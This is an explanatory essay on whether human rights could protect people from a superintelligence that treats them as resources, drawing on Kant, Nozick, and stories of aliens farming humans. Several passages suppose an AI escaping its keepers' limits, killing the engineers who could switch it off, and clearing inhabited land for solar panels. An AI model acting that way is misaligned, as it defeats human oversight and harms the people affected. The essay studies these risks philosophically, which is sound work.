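# Superintelligence and human rights: what would protect people from a far more capable agent that treats them as resources

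## What human rights are, and what it means to treat people as resources

Human rights are norms that aim to protect all people everywhere from severe political, legal and social abuses. James Nickel and Adam Etinson give this definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, with examples such as the rights to a fair trial and to education, and the right not to be tortured. The most influential list is the UN General Assembly's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* from 1948.

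Its drafters were thinking of abuses by other human beings, above all by governments. Even a dictator is human, so he needs soldiers, has to sleep, and eventually dies. A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits, and philosophers have begun to ask what human rights would be worth to people in its power. Livingston and Risse (2019) ask in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* what such machines would owe humans and what humans would owe them.

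### What a right needs in order to protect someone

Most human rights are claim-rights, which always involve at least two parties. Leif Wenar gives the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. B is called the duty-bearer. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. A child's right against abuse has the same structure, except that every other person bears the duty and it doesn't depend on a contract.

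At least in law, a right can exist before anyone has the duty to fulfil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* cites the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick's example of a statute that gives children a share of a dead parent's estate. The children have the right at once, but nobody owes them the money until a court appoints an executor. If people have rights against a machine that no one has built yet, those rights similarly exist before the machine that would have a duty to respect them.

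A right also needs a ground, a reason why this particular being has it. Wenar describes two main kinds of theory. On status theories, people have features, such as rationality, autonomy or ends of their own, that make it fitting to respect them. On instrumental theories, rights are rules that a society should keep because keeping them has good results. Both have a weakness when a much stronger agent is involved. An instrumental ground depends on the sum of everyone's interests, which a newcomer with very large interests could change. A status ground does not depend on that sum, but its defenders have to explain why the chosen feature should matter so much, and the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought that believers in natural rights had offered only "flat assertion".

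Both ideas depend on moral status, which is how much, and in what way, a being's interests count for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, by Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A car has no moral status because, according to *Moral Status*, from Cambridge University Press, it has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it.

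### Moral rights and legal rights

A moral right is a claim to be treated in a certain way that holds whether or not any law recognises it. A legal right is a claim that a legal system recognises and, where the system works, enforces. To show the difference, Nickel and Etinson imagine that an asteroid destroys every state except New Zealand, and that the New Zealanders later find a few survivors living in Iceland without a government. No international law remains, yet the New Zealanders would know that human rights governed how they should treat the survivors.

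The Icelanders would lack an enforcer. Lawyers distinguish "perfect" legal rights, which courts will enforce, from "imperfect" ones, which they will not, such as a claim brought too late. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imperfect rights are unusual in law because legal systems exist largely to put norms into practice. When someone violates a legal right, a court can order compliance or the police can step in. If it is too late for that, the victim typically acquires a second right, for instance to compensation. All of these remedies work only if the courts and police are stronger than the wrongdoer or the wrongdoer obeys anyway.

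A moral right alone has no legal enforcement. It protects its holder when the duty-bearer cares about doing right, or when other people care enough to make trouble for a duty-bearer who does not. Nickel and Etinson concede that existing only as a set of good reasons is "a rather thin form of existence", and they would like moral rights to have legal force as well. Still, a moral right can matter before it becomes law. Opponents of slavery in the United States appealed to a right that much of American law denied, and the Thirteenth Amendment enacted it only in 1865.

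### Life, slavery and equality in dignity

Three articles of the Universal Declaration bear most directly on what a far stronger agent might do to people. Article 3 recognizes everyone's right to life, liberty and security of person. Article 4 bans slavery and servitude in all their forms. Article 1 states that all human beings "are born free and equal in dignity and rights".

The first two protections are among the firmest in human rights law. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a later treaty, states may suspend most rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life or the prohibitions on torture and slavery. Equality in dignity is harder to define. Philosophers take dignity to be a kind of worth, a status or a virtue, but on any reading that supports human rights, all people have it equally. Article 1 adds something to the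 other two because a person can be alive, well fed and free from slavery and still live as somebody's inferior.

The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to bring greater benefits to others. A side constraint forbids a surgeon from taking one unwilling person's organs to save five patients, even though doing so would bring about more good than harm. Few philosophers think the limit is absolute. Wenar cites Thomas Nagel, who defends status-based rights but accepts that some evils are so great that preventing them would justify murdering or torturing an innocent person.

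The size of that exception would matter a great deal for a superintelligence, because the benefits could be enormous. Suppose it could cure most diseases by experimenting on a thousand unwilling people. A strict side constraint rules the experiment out. Simply weighing total benefits against total harms would probably justify it, and people could dispute whether Nagel's exception permits it.

### Kant's rule against using persons merely as means

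Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, published in 1785, is the best-known philosophical rule against treating people as resources. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important because, as Samuel Kerstein points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, people use one another constantly and innocently. For example, customers use waiters to get a meal, and waiters use customers to get tips.

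On one account that Kerstein sets out, an agent uses another person if she does something to or with that person in pursuit of an end and intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to that end. The second condition excludes cases like that of a concert usher who pushes a spectator out of the way to reach a small child about to fall through a balcony railing. The usher acts on the spectator for a purpose, but she does not intend his presence or participation to help her reach the child.

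Kant's example of *merely* using a person is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. Kant argues that the lender cannot share the borrower's end, and philosophers disagree about what "cannot" means. If it means that sharing the end is logically impossible, mugging may not count as mere use, since a victim could conceivably want the mugger to have the money. On Christine Korsgaard's reading, the borrower hides his plan and so prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. This reading seems too broad, because lost hikers who quietly follow a stranger down a mountain also deprive him of a choice, and it would be odd to accuse them of a serious wrong. On a third reading, the lender cannot rationally will the borrower's end because its success would defeat ends of his own that he refuses to give up, such as paying the rent.

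The third reading fits the worst cases best. If a stronger agent raises someone for his organs, the harvest would cut short his own plans. He could not rationally will both those plans and the harvest, even if the agent told him openly what it intended. The reading gives less protection to people whom the agent has bred or persuaded to want nothing except to be harvested.

For most purposes, treating someone as a resource means using or disposing of that person for one's own ends, without consent and with little or no regard for the person's interests. A slaveholder does this, but an employer who bargains with her workers and pays them does not, even though she also uses them.

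### Capability and power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition describes what a mind can do without specifying what it controls. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025) think that talk of "intelligence" has blurred the two. They separate intelligence into capability and power, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even in a world with advanced AI.

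For human rights, power is a more immediate danger than intelligence. A dull general with an army can threaten a great many people, and running a slave ship or a death camp has never required exceptional intelligence. A brilliant system would threaten no one if it controlled nothing and nobody followed its advice. Bostrom would reply that a superintelligent system is unlikely to remain powerless for long, because it could find ways around the limits its keepers set. Whether that is right is an unsettled question of fact. The hardest problem for human rights arises with an agent that has both superior intelligence and power.

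As of late 2026, experts do not agree that any AI system is superintelligent, but capabilities are rising fast. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of test environments that humans can solve in full, the best AI score at release was about 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up. It said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans in all areas. Forecasts differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave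 roughly 60 per cent odds that by the end of 2028 an AI will have a successor built without human involvement, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). These forecasts concern different events, but they are hard to reconcile.

### Five ways a stronger agent might relate to people

An agent with great power over people could stand in at least five relations to them:

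- Food or breeding stock: it rears people for their flesh or organs and decides who has children with whom.
- Labour: it makes people mine ore, and feeds them for as long as they are useful.
- Material, or land to clear: it breaks down human bodies for their chemicals, or covers an inhabited valley with solar panels.
- An obstacle: it kills the engineers who could switch it off.
- A pet: it houses, feeds and amuses people, and decides where they may go.

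An agent that farms people, works them or breaks them down for material is using or consuming them. Clearing inhabited land is a borderline case, because strictly speaking the agent uses the land rather than the people living there. It still counts as consumption, because the agent takes the ground, water and air those people depend on.

If the agent kills the engineers, it wants only their absence, like the usher who pushed the spectator aside. A ban on mere use therefore does not cover the killing, though the right to life does. (Kant would still condemn it, because he also required people to treat one another as ends.) The agent could still have reason to kill the engineers even if a common reassurance is right, that a superintelligence would have little reason to farm or enslave people because machines would do any job better.

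A pet may live a safe and pleasant life with an owner who cares a good deal about its interests, so the owner is not necessarily treating it as a mere resource. People kept in that position would still lose their liberty and equal standing. The dispute over whether a kind owner wrongs them is about domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it.

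The prospect of a superintelligence using people as resources raises three separate questions: whether it would be entitled to, whether it would want to, and whether anything could stop it. These are easy to confuse, but a reassuring answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, slaveholders had no moral right to the people they forced to work, yet for centuries that stopped very few of them. Most adults could overpower any toddler they meet, but they have no wish to.

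## Stories in which a stronger species farms humans, and the argument they make

*The Limits of Trooghaft*, by Desmond Stewart (1972), is a short and very nasty story that first appeared in the magazine *Encounter*. It is set on Earth in the fifth century after its conquest by aliens called Troogs, who are telepathic, faceless and largely gaseous, and who use people for several purposes. Stewart gives the Troogs laws, affections and, in one case, a troubled conscience, and the plot depends on how much each of these helps the humans.

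### The four castes and the game laws

The Troogs rename our species *homo insipiens*, roughly "senseless man", and sort people into four castes. One caste, the Housemen, are pets. Young Troogs keep them in cages with glass-walled nesting boxes and watch them mate. The law requires owners to put sick pets to death, and since bronchitis is common, pets die young. Some owners try to save a favourite, but they stop trying once someone assures them that the sick are happier dead.

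Capons, the largest caste, are raised for meat. They live in small cages at a steady 22 degrees, under pink light that keeps them docile and helps fatten them, and they never see the sky. The Troogs cut out the Capons' tongues to keep the sheds quiet, and sell the tongues as a delicacy.

Hound-men hunt other people. The Troogs breed them for speed and ruthlessness, underfeed them, and let none live past thirty. Their prey are the quarry-men, a caste that began with rebels who held out in remote valleys and caves. The Troogs preserved these rebels, partly because they were flattered to have beaten such a tough enemy.

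Quarry-men have what looks like legal protection. Troogs may not hunt young children or pregnant women, and for eight months of each year they may not hunt anyone in the caste. But every five years the Troogs hold the Nova Feast to commemorate a great escape in their history, and all the rules lapse because the demand for protein has become overpowering.

The game laws do some good. They let the story's hero, a young quarry-man called Blake, climb to a ruined library every morning and read without fear. But they all serve the Troogs. Sparing children and pregnant women presumably keeps up the stock, as it does with deer. The hunt supplies gourmets, who prefer wild flesh to capon, and gives scholars something to study. Troog moralists like to praise the quarry's courage to a generation they think has gone soft.

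A Troog who kills a pregnant woman in the closed season breaks a duty to other Troogs, but none to her. Similarly, a poacher who shoots a doe out of season wrongs the landowner or the state, and the doe has no case against him. The woman benefits from the rule but has no claim-right under it, and the Troogs can cancel it without asking her.

The game laws stop applying during the feast, when the Troogs most want to eat people. Such a rule, unlike a side constraint, therefore gives people little protection when they most need it.

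### The Troog who came to pity people

Blake wonders whether Troogs might have a conscience, and his friends laugh at him. One morning he finds an old typewriter on his table in the library, with a message asking if he is ready to communicate. The message is from a Troog who passed a meat shop at the last Nova Feast, saw twenty women hanging from hooks, and shuddered. He asked himself whether this was "Trooghaft", the Troog equivalent of "humanity".

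The Troog objects to eating people partly for the sake of his own species. Troogs ate no flesh before they reached Earth. They took up the habit by reading the minds of lower creatures and copying them, and he believes it has made them quarrelsome and diseased. He also objects for the sake of the victims. He says that men can never be the equals of Troogs, but that small creatures can suffer too, and he sees no reason to sacrifice a whole life for the pleasure of one meal.

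Blake asks the Troog whether he is powerful enough to make other Troogs follow his example. The Troog answers that he can at least do what Akhenaten did. Akhenaten was an Egyptian pharaoh whose religious reforms barely outlasted him. When Blake points out that people soon relapsed, the Troog does not respond. Blake decides to trust him anyway and stays in the city for the feast, while most quarry-men leave for the mountains. His partner Janine stays too, out of loyalty.

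On the first day of the feast, hound-men break into their cellar and chase Janine down a sewer. That evening three Troog friends visit Blake's correspondent, who is sitting out the feast in his hall. They tell him that "Trooghaft is what Troogs do together", but he feels no craving for flesh and resists. Hound-men then drag in a captive woman, evidently Janine, and put her in a cauldron of cold water over a fire. The friends took the method from a human recipe that recommends slow heating as the humane way to cook lobster. The correspondent holds out for a while, but the smell is very good, and he eats. Three days later he types a confession to Blake, complaining that his stomach feels heavy, and hound-men close in on the library.

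Metcalfe (2022), in *Making Aliens of Us*, reads the Troog as a satire on philosophical vegetarianism, particularly the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley's. On her reading, he cares mainly about the nobility of his own species and fails to act on the convictions he professes. Much in the text supports her. For instance, the Troog ignores Blake's attempts to tell him about his wife and children. But he also says that he has watched women tremble on their way to the knife and pitied them, and nothing suggests that he is lying. The relapse is more worrying if the pity was real, because a reader then can't dismiss him as a hypocrite. He understood that people suffer, thought it wrong to kill them for food, and ate human meat anyway when his friends served it.

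Blake also gave up a protection that did not depend on anyone's goodwill. He and Janine could have hidden in the mountains, which were vast, though not safe. Instead, he trusted a Troog who had said that his hall would become a sanctuary, though nobody had the power to hold the Troog to it.

### Wells's Martians and Knight's cookbook

Stories in which a stronger species feeds on humans go back at least to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898). In the novel, Martians land in England with far better machines than ours, take blood from living people and inject it into their own veins. The narrator is horrified, but he adds that an intelligent rabbit would find our meat-eating repulsive too.

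Later the narrator meets an artilleryman on Putney Hill who predicts that the Martians will keep people in cages and breed them. They will make pets of some and teach them tricks, and train others to hunt those who are still free. These roles include all the castes in Stewart's story, published seventy-four years later. The narrator protests that no human being would hunt other people for the Martians, and the artilleryman replies that some men would do it cheerfully. The artilleryman plans to live in the London drains. Bacteria kill the Martians before his predictions can be tested.

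In Damon Knight's "To Serve Man" (1950), piglike aliens called the Kanamit offer humanity peace and plenty, apparently without conditions, according to a *Book Review* (2023) of Knight's collection *Far Out*. They provide cheap power, end hunger and stop explosives from working. The blog post *"To Serve Man" by Damon Knight* (2014) describes how a sceptic named Grigori asks hard questions, but people stop listening to him once an alien passes a lie-detector test. Grigori later discovers that an alien book called *How to Serve Man* is a cookbook.

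The lie detector was built for humans and may not work on a Kanamit. The alien could also have passed by telling the truth, because a farmer also wants his pigs to be peaceful and well fed. Good treatment by a much stronger agent is weak evidence that it values people for their own sake, because an agent fattening them would treat them just as well for a time.

### The role-reversal argument

Readers of these stories tend to feel that they prove something about how humans treat animals. The argument, usually left unstated, goes roughly like this:

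1. Humans are entitled to farm and hunt animals because humans are far more capable than animals.
2. If superior capability entitles humans to do this, it gives the same entitlement over humans to any being as far above them as they are above animals.
3. There could be such a being.
4. Therefore, such a being would be entitled to farm and hunt humans.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it intolerable has to reject at least one of them, but the argument doesn't show which one. Nozick makes this point about consistency arguments in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but can only do it where the swing would smash a cow's skull. Most people think he shouldn't swing. If they then can't find a principle that separates killing the cow for this fun from killing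 it for the taste of beef, they might give up beef, but they might instead decide that swinging the bat is all right.

In *The War of the Worlds*, Wells compares the Martians' treatment of humans with humans' treatment of other species and peoples, and draws opposite lessons from it. In the opening chapter, *The Eve of the War*, the narrator uses the comparison to excuse the Martians. He recalls what humans did to the bison, the dodo and the people of Tasmania, and asks whether we are "such apostles of mercy" that we can complain about the Martians. Much later, after days of hiding from them, he uses it to criticize humans, saying that the war has surely taught people to pity the animals in their power.

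The first of these lessons is weaker than it sounds. A thief is in a poor position to lecture the man who robs him, but the robbery is still wrong. Most of the Martians' victims had not exterminated anyone either, and the Tasmanians certainly had not. (Wells thought that they had died out completely, but they have living descendants.)

In a modern version, the philosopher Lisa Kretz's *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion* (2015), aliens keep humans in pens, milk them and hunt them in season on game reserves. The human narrator suspects that the aliens found evidence of how people treated "lesser species" and took it as a justification. She asks them to imagine a third species, stronger still, that likes to eat aliens. They would surely want that species to act with care. This is the role-reversal argument again, now addressed to the stronger party. The aliens could escape it in the same ways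 that humans can, and they might ignore it if they were confident that nothing stronger was coming.

There are at least five ways out for someone who accepts that the argument is valid:

- *Stop using animals.* Humans were never entitled to farm and hunt them, so their practice sets no precedent for anyone else.
- *Replace capability with a threshold.* Humans may use animals because animals lack something that people have, such as reason, and people would still have it however clever another being became.
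- *Appeal to species loyalty.* Humans may put humans first, although a Troog could say the same about Troogs.
- *Deny that the gap could be so wide.* A being might think faster and better than people do without standing to them as they stand to pigs, since people can already reason and argue.
- *Accept the conclusion.* If moral status keeps rising with capacity, as it does on graded views, a sufficiently superior being might really be entitled to use people.

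The first of these would require the largest change in how most people live, and the last would give up the idea that everyone must respect human rights. The middle three deserve some suspicion because they would conveniently let people keep both their diet and their rights.

### Whether farmed people benefit from the farm

In his last message, the Troog who relapsed offers Blake the excuse that nobody would feed capons if Troogs didn't eat them, or make game laws if Troogs didn't hunt quarry. At least people now get to live for a season, he says, and in good health.

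Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, called this argument "the logic of the larder" in *The Humanities of Diet*, and he spent decades attacking it. Its defenders included the Victorian critic Leslie Stephen, who wrote that nobody had a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Salt's letter to The Spectator, *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, quotes Arthur Conan Doyle making a similar point.

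The economist Robin Hanson gives a modern defence of eating meat in *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral*. He argues that when shoppers buy less meat, farmers raise fewer animals and grow more of something else, such as asparagus. The pigs the shoppers hoped to save do not live longer, because they never exist.

Hanson is probably right about the asparagus, but the Troog's version fits the facts less well. Humans ran the planet before the Troogs came and would presumably have gone on having children without them, so although a particular capon may owe her existence to the farm, humanity does not. The excuse works only if Blake treats the conquest as inevitable. Life in a small cage without a tongue also hardly seems better than no life at all. As for health, Troogs kill sick pets, and few quarry-men live long enough to get heart disease or cancer.

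A kinder Troog on an emptier planet could avoid these problems, so the excuse needs a more general answer, and Salt gave several. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), he has a pig tell Stephen that it did not purchase life "on condition of my own butchery". Nobody consulted the pig, so it had no bargain to keep. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), Salt argues that if an animal owes something in return for the benefit of being born, that debt could justify almost any treatment. The Prindle Institute (2022) extends this to people, since the same reasoning would seem to allow someone to breed humans and sell them into slavery.

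Salt also thought that comparing a life with non-existence was nonsense, because non-existence has no qualities, good or bad. The New York Review of Books credits him with the first serious discussion of what philosophers now call the replaceability argument, but this objection seems too strong. If nobody can compare a life with non-existence, nobody can say that it would be better not to create a child whose whole life will be agony, and most people are confident that it would be.

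He took a better point from an 1883 parliamentary debate on pigeon-shooting. Sir Herbert Maxwell told the House of Commons that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that members had to consider a pigeon that already existed, not one that didn't exist yet.

Nozick's reply rests on the same thought, and it works even if life is a benefit. Suppose that population problems have led every couple to limit their children to a fixed number. One couple at the limit proposes to have another child, whom they will kill at the age of three and perhaps eat. They point out that the child will not exist at all unless the others agree, and that three years of life are better than none. Both statements may be true, but hardly anyone would agree to the plan. Nozick argues that once a person exists, some things may not be done to him "even by those who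 created him", although his life would still be good on the whole. The child has claims against his parents even if they had him in order to violate those claims.

The couple, like the Troog, confuse what someone has gained from an arrangement with what others may now do to him. A surgeon who saves a man's life has in a sense given him every year that follows, but that doesn't entitle her to take one of his kidneys ten years later.

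Defenders of the larder argument can answer that children are a special case. In the Prindle Institute's version of this reply, humans are cognitively very different from other animals; for instance, they develop identities and have a sense of their past. That may be a good reason to treat humans differently, but the argument then rests entirely on the animals' lower status rather than on the supposed gift of existence. Nozick allows that animals' claims may carry less weight than people's, but he says that breeding animals for a purpose would not make those claims disappear.

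The Troog cannot use this answer, because his capons are human. To defend eating them, he would have to say that a being so far above people need not respect their claims. That is the conclusion of the role-reversal argument, and his remark about who feeds the capons doesn't support it.

### From farming to clearing land

In *The War of the Worlds*, an artilleryman compares humans under the Martians to ants, which build cities and fight wars until people want them out of the way. The narrator adds that humans are "eatable ants". A superintelligent AI would not need meat, and it is hard to see what it would gain from hunting, but some AI researchers fear that it would remove humans who were in its way, much as people do with ants.

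In a film the Guardian released in November 2023, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he did not expect AI to hate people, but thought truly autonomous AIs would by default treat them much as humans treat animals. Humans have a lot of affection for animals, he said, but do not ask their permission when they want a highway between two cities. He also thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would end up covering the entire surface of the Earth.

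This would be habitat loss, which is a different threat from farming. The quarry-men survive because the Troogs enjoy hunting them, but people building a road have no such reason to spare the ants under it. An AI with no use for people would have no motive to cage them, but it would also lack the Troogs' motive for keeping some of them alive.

The change also makes the role-reversal argument harder to escape. Someone who is ashamed after reading Stewart can stop eating meat, but few people could give up roads, houses and ploughed fields. Even Salt, who thought butchering oxen and sheep quite unnecessary, accepted in *The Humanities of Diet* that killing garden and household pests was necessary. An AI that wanted a valley for its solar panels might class the people who lived there as pests. Humans do sometimes reroute a road to protect wildlife, but usually only for a rare species. An AI that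 followed the same policy might protect people only once a few thousand were left.

An AI that destroyed people by clearing the land they lived on could not use the excuse that they owed it their existence, because they were there before it. It could try that excuse later on people it had bred, but Nozick's reply would apply to them.

Some people hope that feeling will set humans apart once intelligence no longer does. beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?*, a partial repost of a Vox article, quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn on this hope. She observes that people now calm their anxiety about clever machines by saying that true consciousness lies in emotion, perception and experience, which we share with animals. For centuries people held that animals, lacking reason, were not conscious at all. If feeling is what counts, a machine that felt nothing would not rank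 above people, however intelligent it was, and would have no entitlement under the role-reversal argument. But then humans cannot use their intelligence to justify what they do to pigs. An AI with feelings, perhaps richer than ours, would raise the problem again.

An obvious objection to the comparison is that animals had no influence over what humans came to want. People, however, choose what data to train an AI on and what behaviour to reward, and they can test a system before they give it any power. Nobody in Wells's or Stewart's story gets this chance, because the Martians and the Troogs arrive from space with their characters already formed.

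This is an important difference, though it may not be large enough. Developers create a modern AI system by running an automated search for a neural network that does well in training, rather than by writing it line by line, and they only partly understand how the result works. Humans therefore have far more influence over AI than pigs had over us, but considerably less than an engineer has over a bridge. Sutskever seems to accept both points. In the same film he said that the beliefs and desires of the first AIs to match human abilities would be extremely important, so people had to program them correctly. He expected the outcome in his highway analogy if they did not.

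The objection is also about what an AI would want, not what it would be entitled to do. If Nozick is right that a child's claims against his parents do not depend on who made whom, then presumably our claims against an AI would not depend on our having made it. They would have to rest on something about us, and they would hold equally against a Troog.

In Stewart's story, the Troogs were not carnivores by nature and learned from human minds to eat flesh. In the ruined library, Blake shows his Troog accounts of Socrates and Jesus, and the other Troogs learn how to cook a lobster. This way of learning fits AI better than it fits most aliens, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes both a detailed record of how people treat weaker creatures and many arguments against that treatment. It is hard to predict which of these would have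 more influence on a far more capable system.

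## Whether a higher being could be entitled to use humans

The being in the role-reversal argument is as far above humans as humans are above cattle. If it existed, what it could rightly do to us would depend partly on how moral status varies with capacity. There are two main views about this.

### The graded view and the threshold view

On the graded view, moral status keeps rising with capacity. A chimpanzee matters more than a lizard, a person more than a chimpanzee, and the new being would matter more than a person. On the threshold view, all beings above some level of capacity have the same moral status. Cattle are below that level, while people and the new being are both above it, so people and the new being would matter equally.

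The usual term "full moral status" suggests the threshold view, but it does not show that this view is correct, because philosophers chose the term when they knew of nobody to put above humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees and use the term for the highest degree. Most philosophers put humans there. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* compares this to a fuel gauge that reads "full" for humans.

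They also disagree about which capacity counts. Schwitzgebel discusses three candidates: feeling pleasure and pain, reasoning about duties, and flourishing in activities such as friendship, work and play. A superintelligence might surpass people in one of these and lack another. The hardest case for human rights is a being that surpasses people in all three.

Even on the graded view, higher status does not by itself imply a right to use people. If the new being and a human were caught in a fire, and a rescuer could save only one of them from a bad burn, perhaps the rescuer should save the being because of its higher status. It wouldn't follow that the being may burn people for its own benefit.

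### Nozick's three levels

Nozick considers a position that he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, is the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Under the combined position, people may sacrifice an animal only if others gain more than the animal loses. Human beings are also protected by side constraints, which forbid sacrificing a person for the benefit of other people or animals.

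The combined position protects animals more than it may seem to. Nozick asks whether it would be acceptable to snap your fingers to music if you knew that, through some strange causal connection, the snap would kill 10,000 contented cows. Under the combined position it would be wrong, because the pleasure of snapping is far smaller than the loss to the cows. A higher being therefore could not treat lower beings however it liked.

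Nozick thinks a Kantian has some reason to accept an arrangement like this. Presumably something lies between a person and a stone, and we could expect to reach it by removing or reducing some of a person's features. But Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, warns against treating the slogan as Nozick's considered view, and Nozick himself calls the position too minimal. For example, he asks whether it would be all right to breed contented natural slaves, and he doubts utilitarianism is adequate even for animals.

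A few pages later in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he turns the question round. Could beings from another galaxy stand to us as we usually think we stand to animals? If so, could they use us whenever the total benefit was large enough? If reducing a person's features lowers moral status, increasing them might raise it. Nozick describes a hierarchy with three levels:

- *Top:* nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
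- *Middle:* others may sacrifice the being for the sake of beings higher on the scale, but not for the sake of its equals.
- *Bottom:* others may sacrifice the being for the sake of its equals or of anyone higher.

Most people assume that humans have the highest moral status and animals the lowest. Nozick suggests that humans might rank between animals and some higher being. Both views forbid sacrificing a person for another person or for an animal, so they give the same verdicts as long as people never meet a higher being. Our long experience of condemning murder and slavery therefore can't show whether people are protected from everyone or only from their equals and inferiors.

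Readers of Stewart's story rarely side with the Troogs, but those readers are all human and may favor their own species. The Troogs are also a poor test of whether a higher being could be entitled to use humans, since they seem no better than people at moral reasoning.

Nozick imagines aliens who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that our psychologists have identified, and who claim to go on through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they say their moral maturity lets them see that they are permitted to sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. Nozick replies that a later stage isn't always a better one, since senility also comes after earlier stages.

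A more ordinary reason for suspicion is that the aliens would benefit. If a doctor told a patient that he ought to give her one of his kidneys, for reasons too advanced to explain, he would be wise to get a second opinion. This doesn't prove the aliens wrong. People reasonably believe mathematicians whose proofs they can't follow, but other mathematicians have usually checked those proofs, and accepting a proof doesn't normally harm the people who accept it.

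### The utility monster

Nozick's best-known objection to utilitarianism is the utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than the victim loses. If each person's life is worth 100 units of well-being to that person, and the monster gains 1,000 units by consuming it, every death raises total well-being by 900 units.

If the monster ate all 10,000 people in a town, they would lose a million units of well-being and the monster would gain ten million. Simple utilitarianism therefore requires the town to feed everyone to the monster, and a resident who hid would be acting wrongly. Each death adds as much as the last, so the theory gives no reason to stop while anyone is left.

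Real appetites fade, so suppose each life gives the monster one unit less than the one before. The 900th life still gives it 101 units, but the 901st gives 100, which equals the victim's loss. The theory now requires 900 deaths, for a net gain of 405,450 units. The other 9,100 residents are safe, but the first 900 have no more grounds for complaint than before.

Defending rights as rules that usually produce good results does little to protect people from a utility monster, a being that gains more from using people than they lose. Once such a being exists, the rule with the best results would make an exception for it.

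A side constraint forbids killing the first person as strictly as the last. It binds the monster and any neighbours who might want to help it to increase total welfare. But it does not settle who should get an unowned dose of medicine that would give the monster 1,000 units of welfare or a person 100. If the constraint has Nagel's exception for preventing very great evils, giving the monster pleasure would not qualify. Sparing the monster terrible agony might be a harder case.

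Giving priority to the worse off can reduce the number of deaths without imposing a constraint. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson 1999) discusses this idea, which Derek Parfit called the Priority View. Under this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the monster is already so happy that each unit it gains counts for less than a tenth as much as a unit lost by a resident, nobody should feed it. But if it gained 2,000 units per life, each unit would have to count for less than a twentieth as much. If the monster were miserable, the view would not discount its gains at all.

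Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that the hypothetical utility monster could become real, because some digital minds might get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. Well-being that intense may be hard to imagine.

Nozick also points out that people would be utility monsters to cattle if they always gained much more from using an animal than the animal lost. The combined position would then let people sacrifice animals almost every time, which he thinks may make animals too subordinate to persons. If it does, humans in the middle level are better protected too, because a being as far above us as we are above cattle could not use us merely because it would gain more than we would lose.

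### Why differences above the line should not matter

The threshold view avoids all this by giving the higher being and humans equal moral status. Its defenders then have to explain why a difference in capacity matters so much between beings on opposite sides of the threshold but not at all between beings above it.

Arneson calls a version of this difficulty the Singer Problem, after the philosopher Peter Singer. People commonly justify ranking humans above other animals by citing humans' superior mental abilities. But those abilities also vary among humans, so the same reasoning seems to rank some humans above others. Arneson compares the threshold view to a rule that bases moral status on height and makes everyone over six feet a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, one can fairly ask why someone seven feet tall doesn't rank higher still.

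The best-known answer comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people are entitled to equal justice because they have a capacity for a conception of their own good and for a sense of justice. He treated this capacity as a range property, which a being either has or lacks even though the features it depends on vary. Being inside a circle is a property of this kind, since points at different distances from the centre are all equally inside.

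The circle shows that a range property is possible, but Arneson objects that Rawls gives no good reason to use one here. People differ in how committed they are to fairness and in how well they can work out what is fair, and Rawls doesn't say how much of either is enough. Replacing the sharp line with a wide grey area would solve part of the problem, since a tiny difference would no longer separate a person from a non-person. But it would not explain why the gap between a barely qualified person and a saintly genius should not matter.

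Another way to defend equality is to find a feature that doesn't come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons have second-order volitions: they want certain desires of theirs to be the ones that move them to act. An addict has one if he wants his desire to quit to prevail over his desire for the drug. Arneson imagines a kind of deer that sometimes feels a brief revulsion against its desire to graze and wills the desire to stop, without reflecting on it before or after. The deer would have a second-order volition, but hardly anyone would call it a person for that reason.

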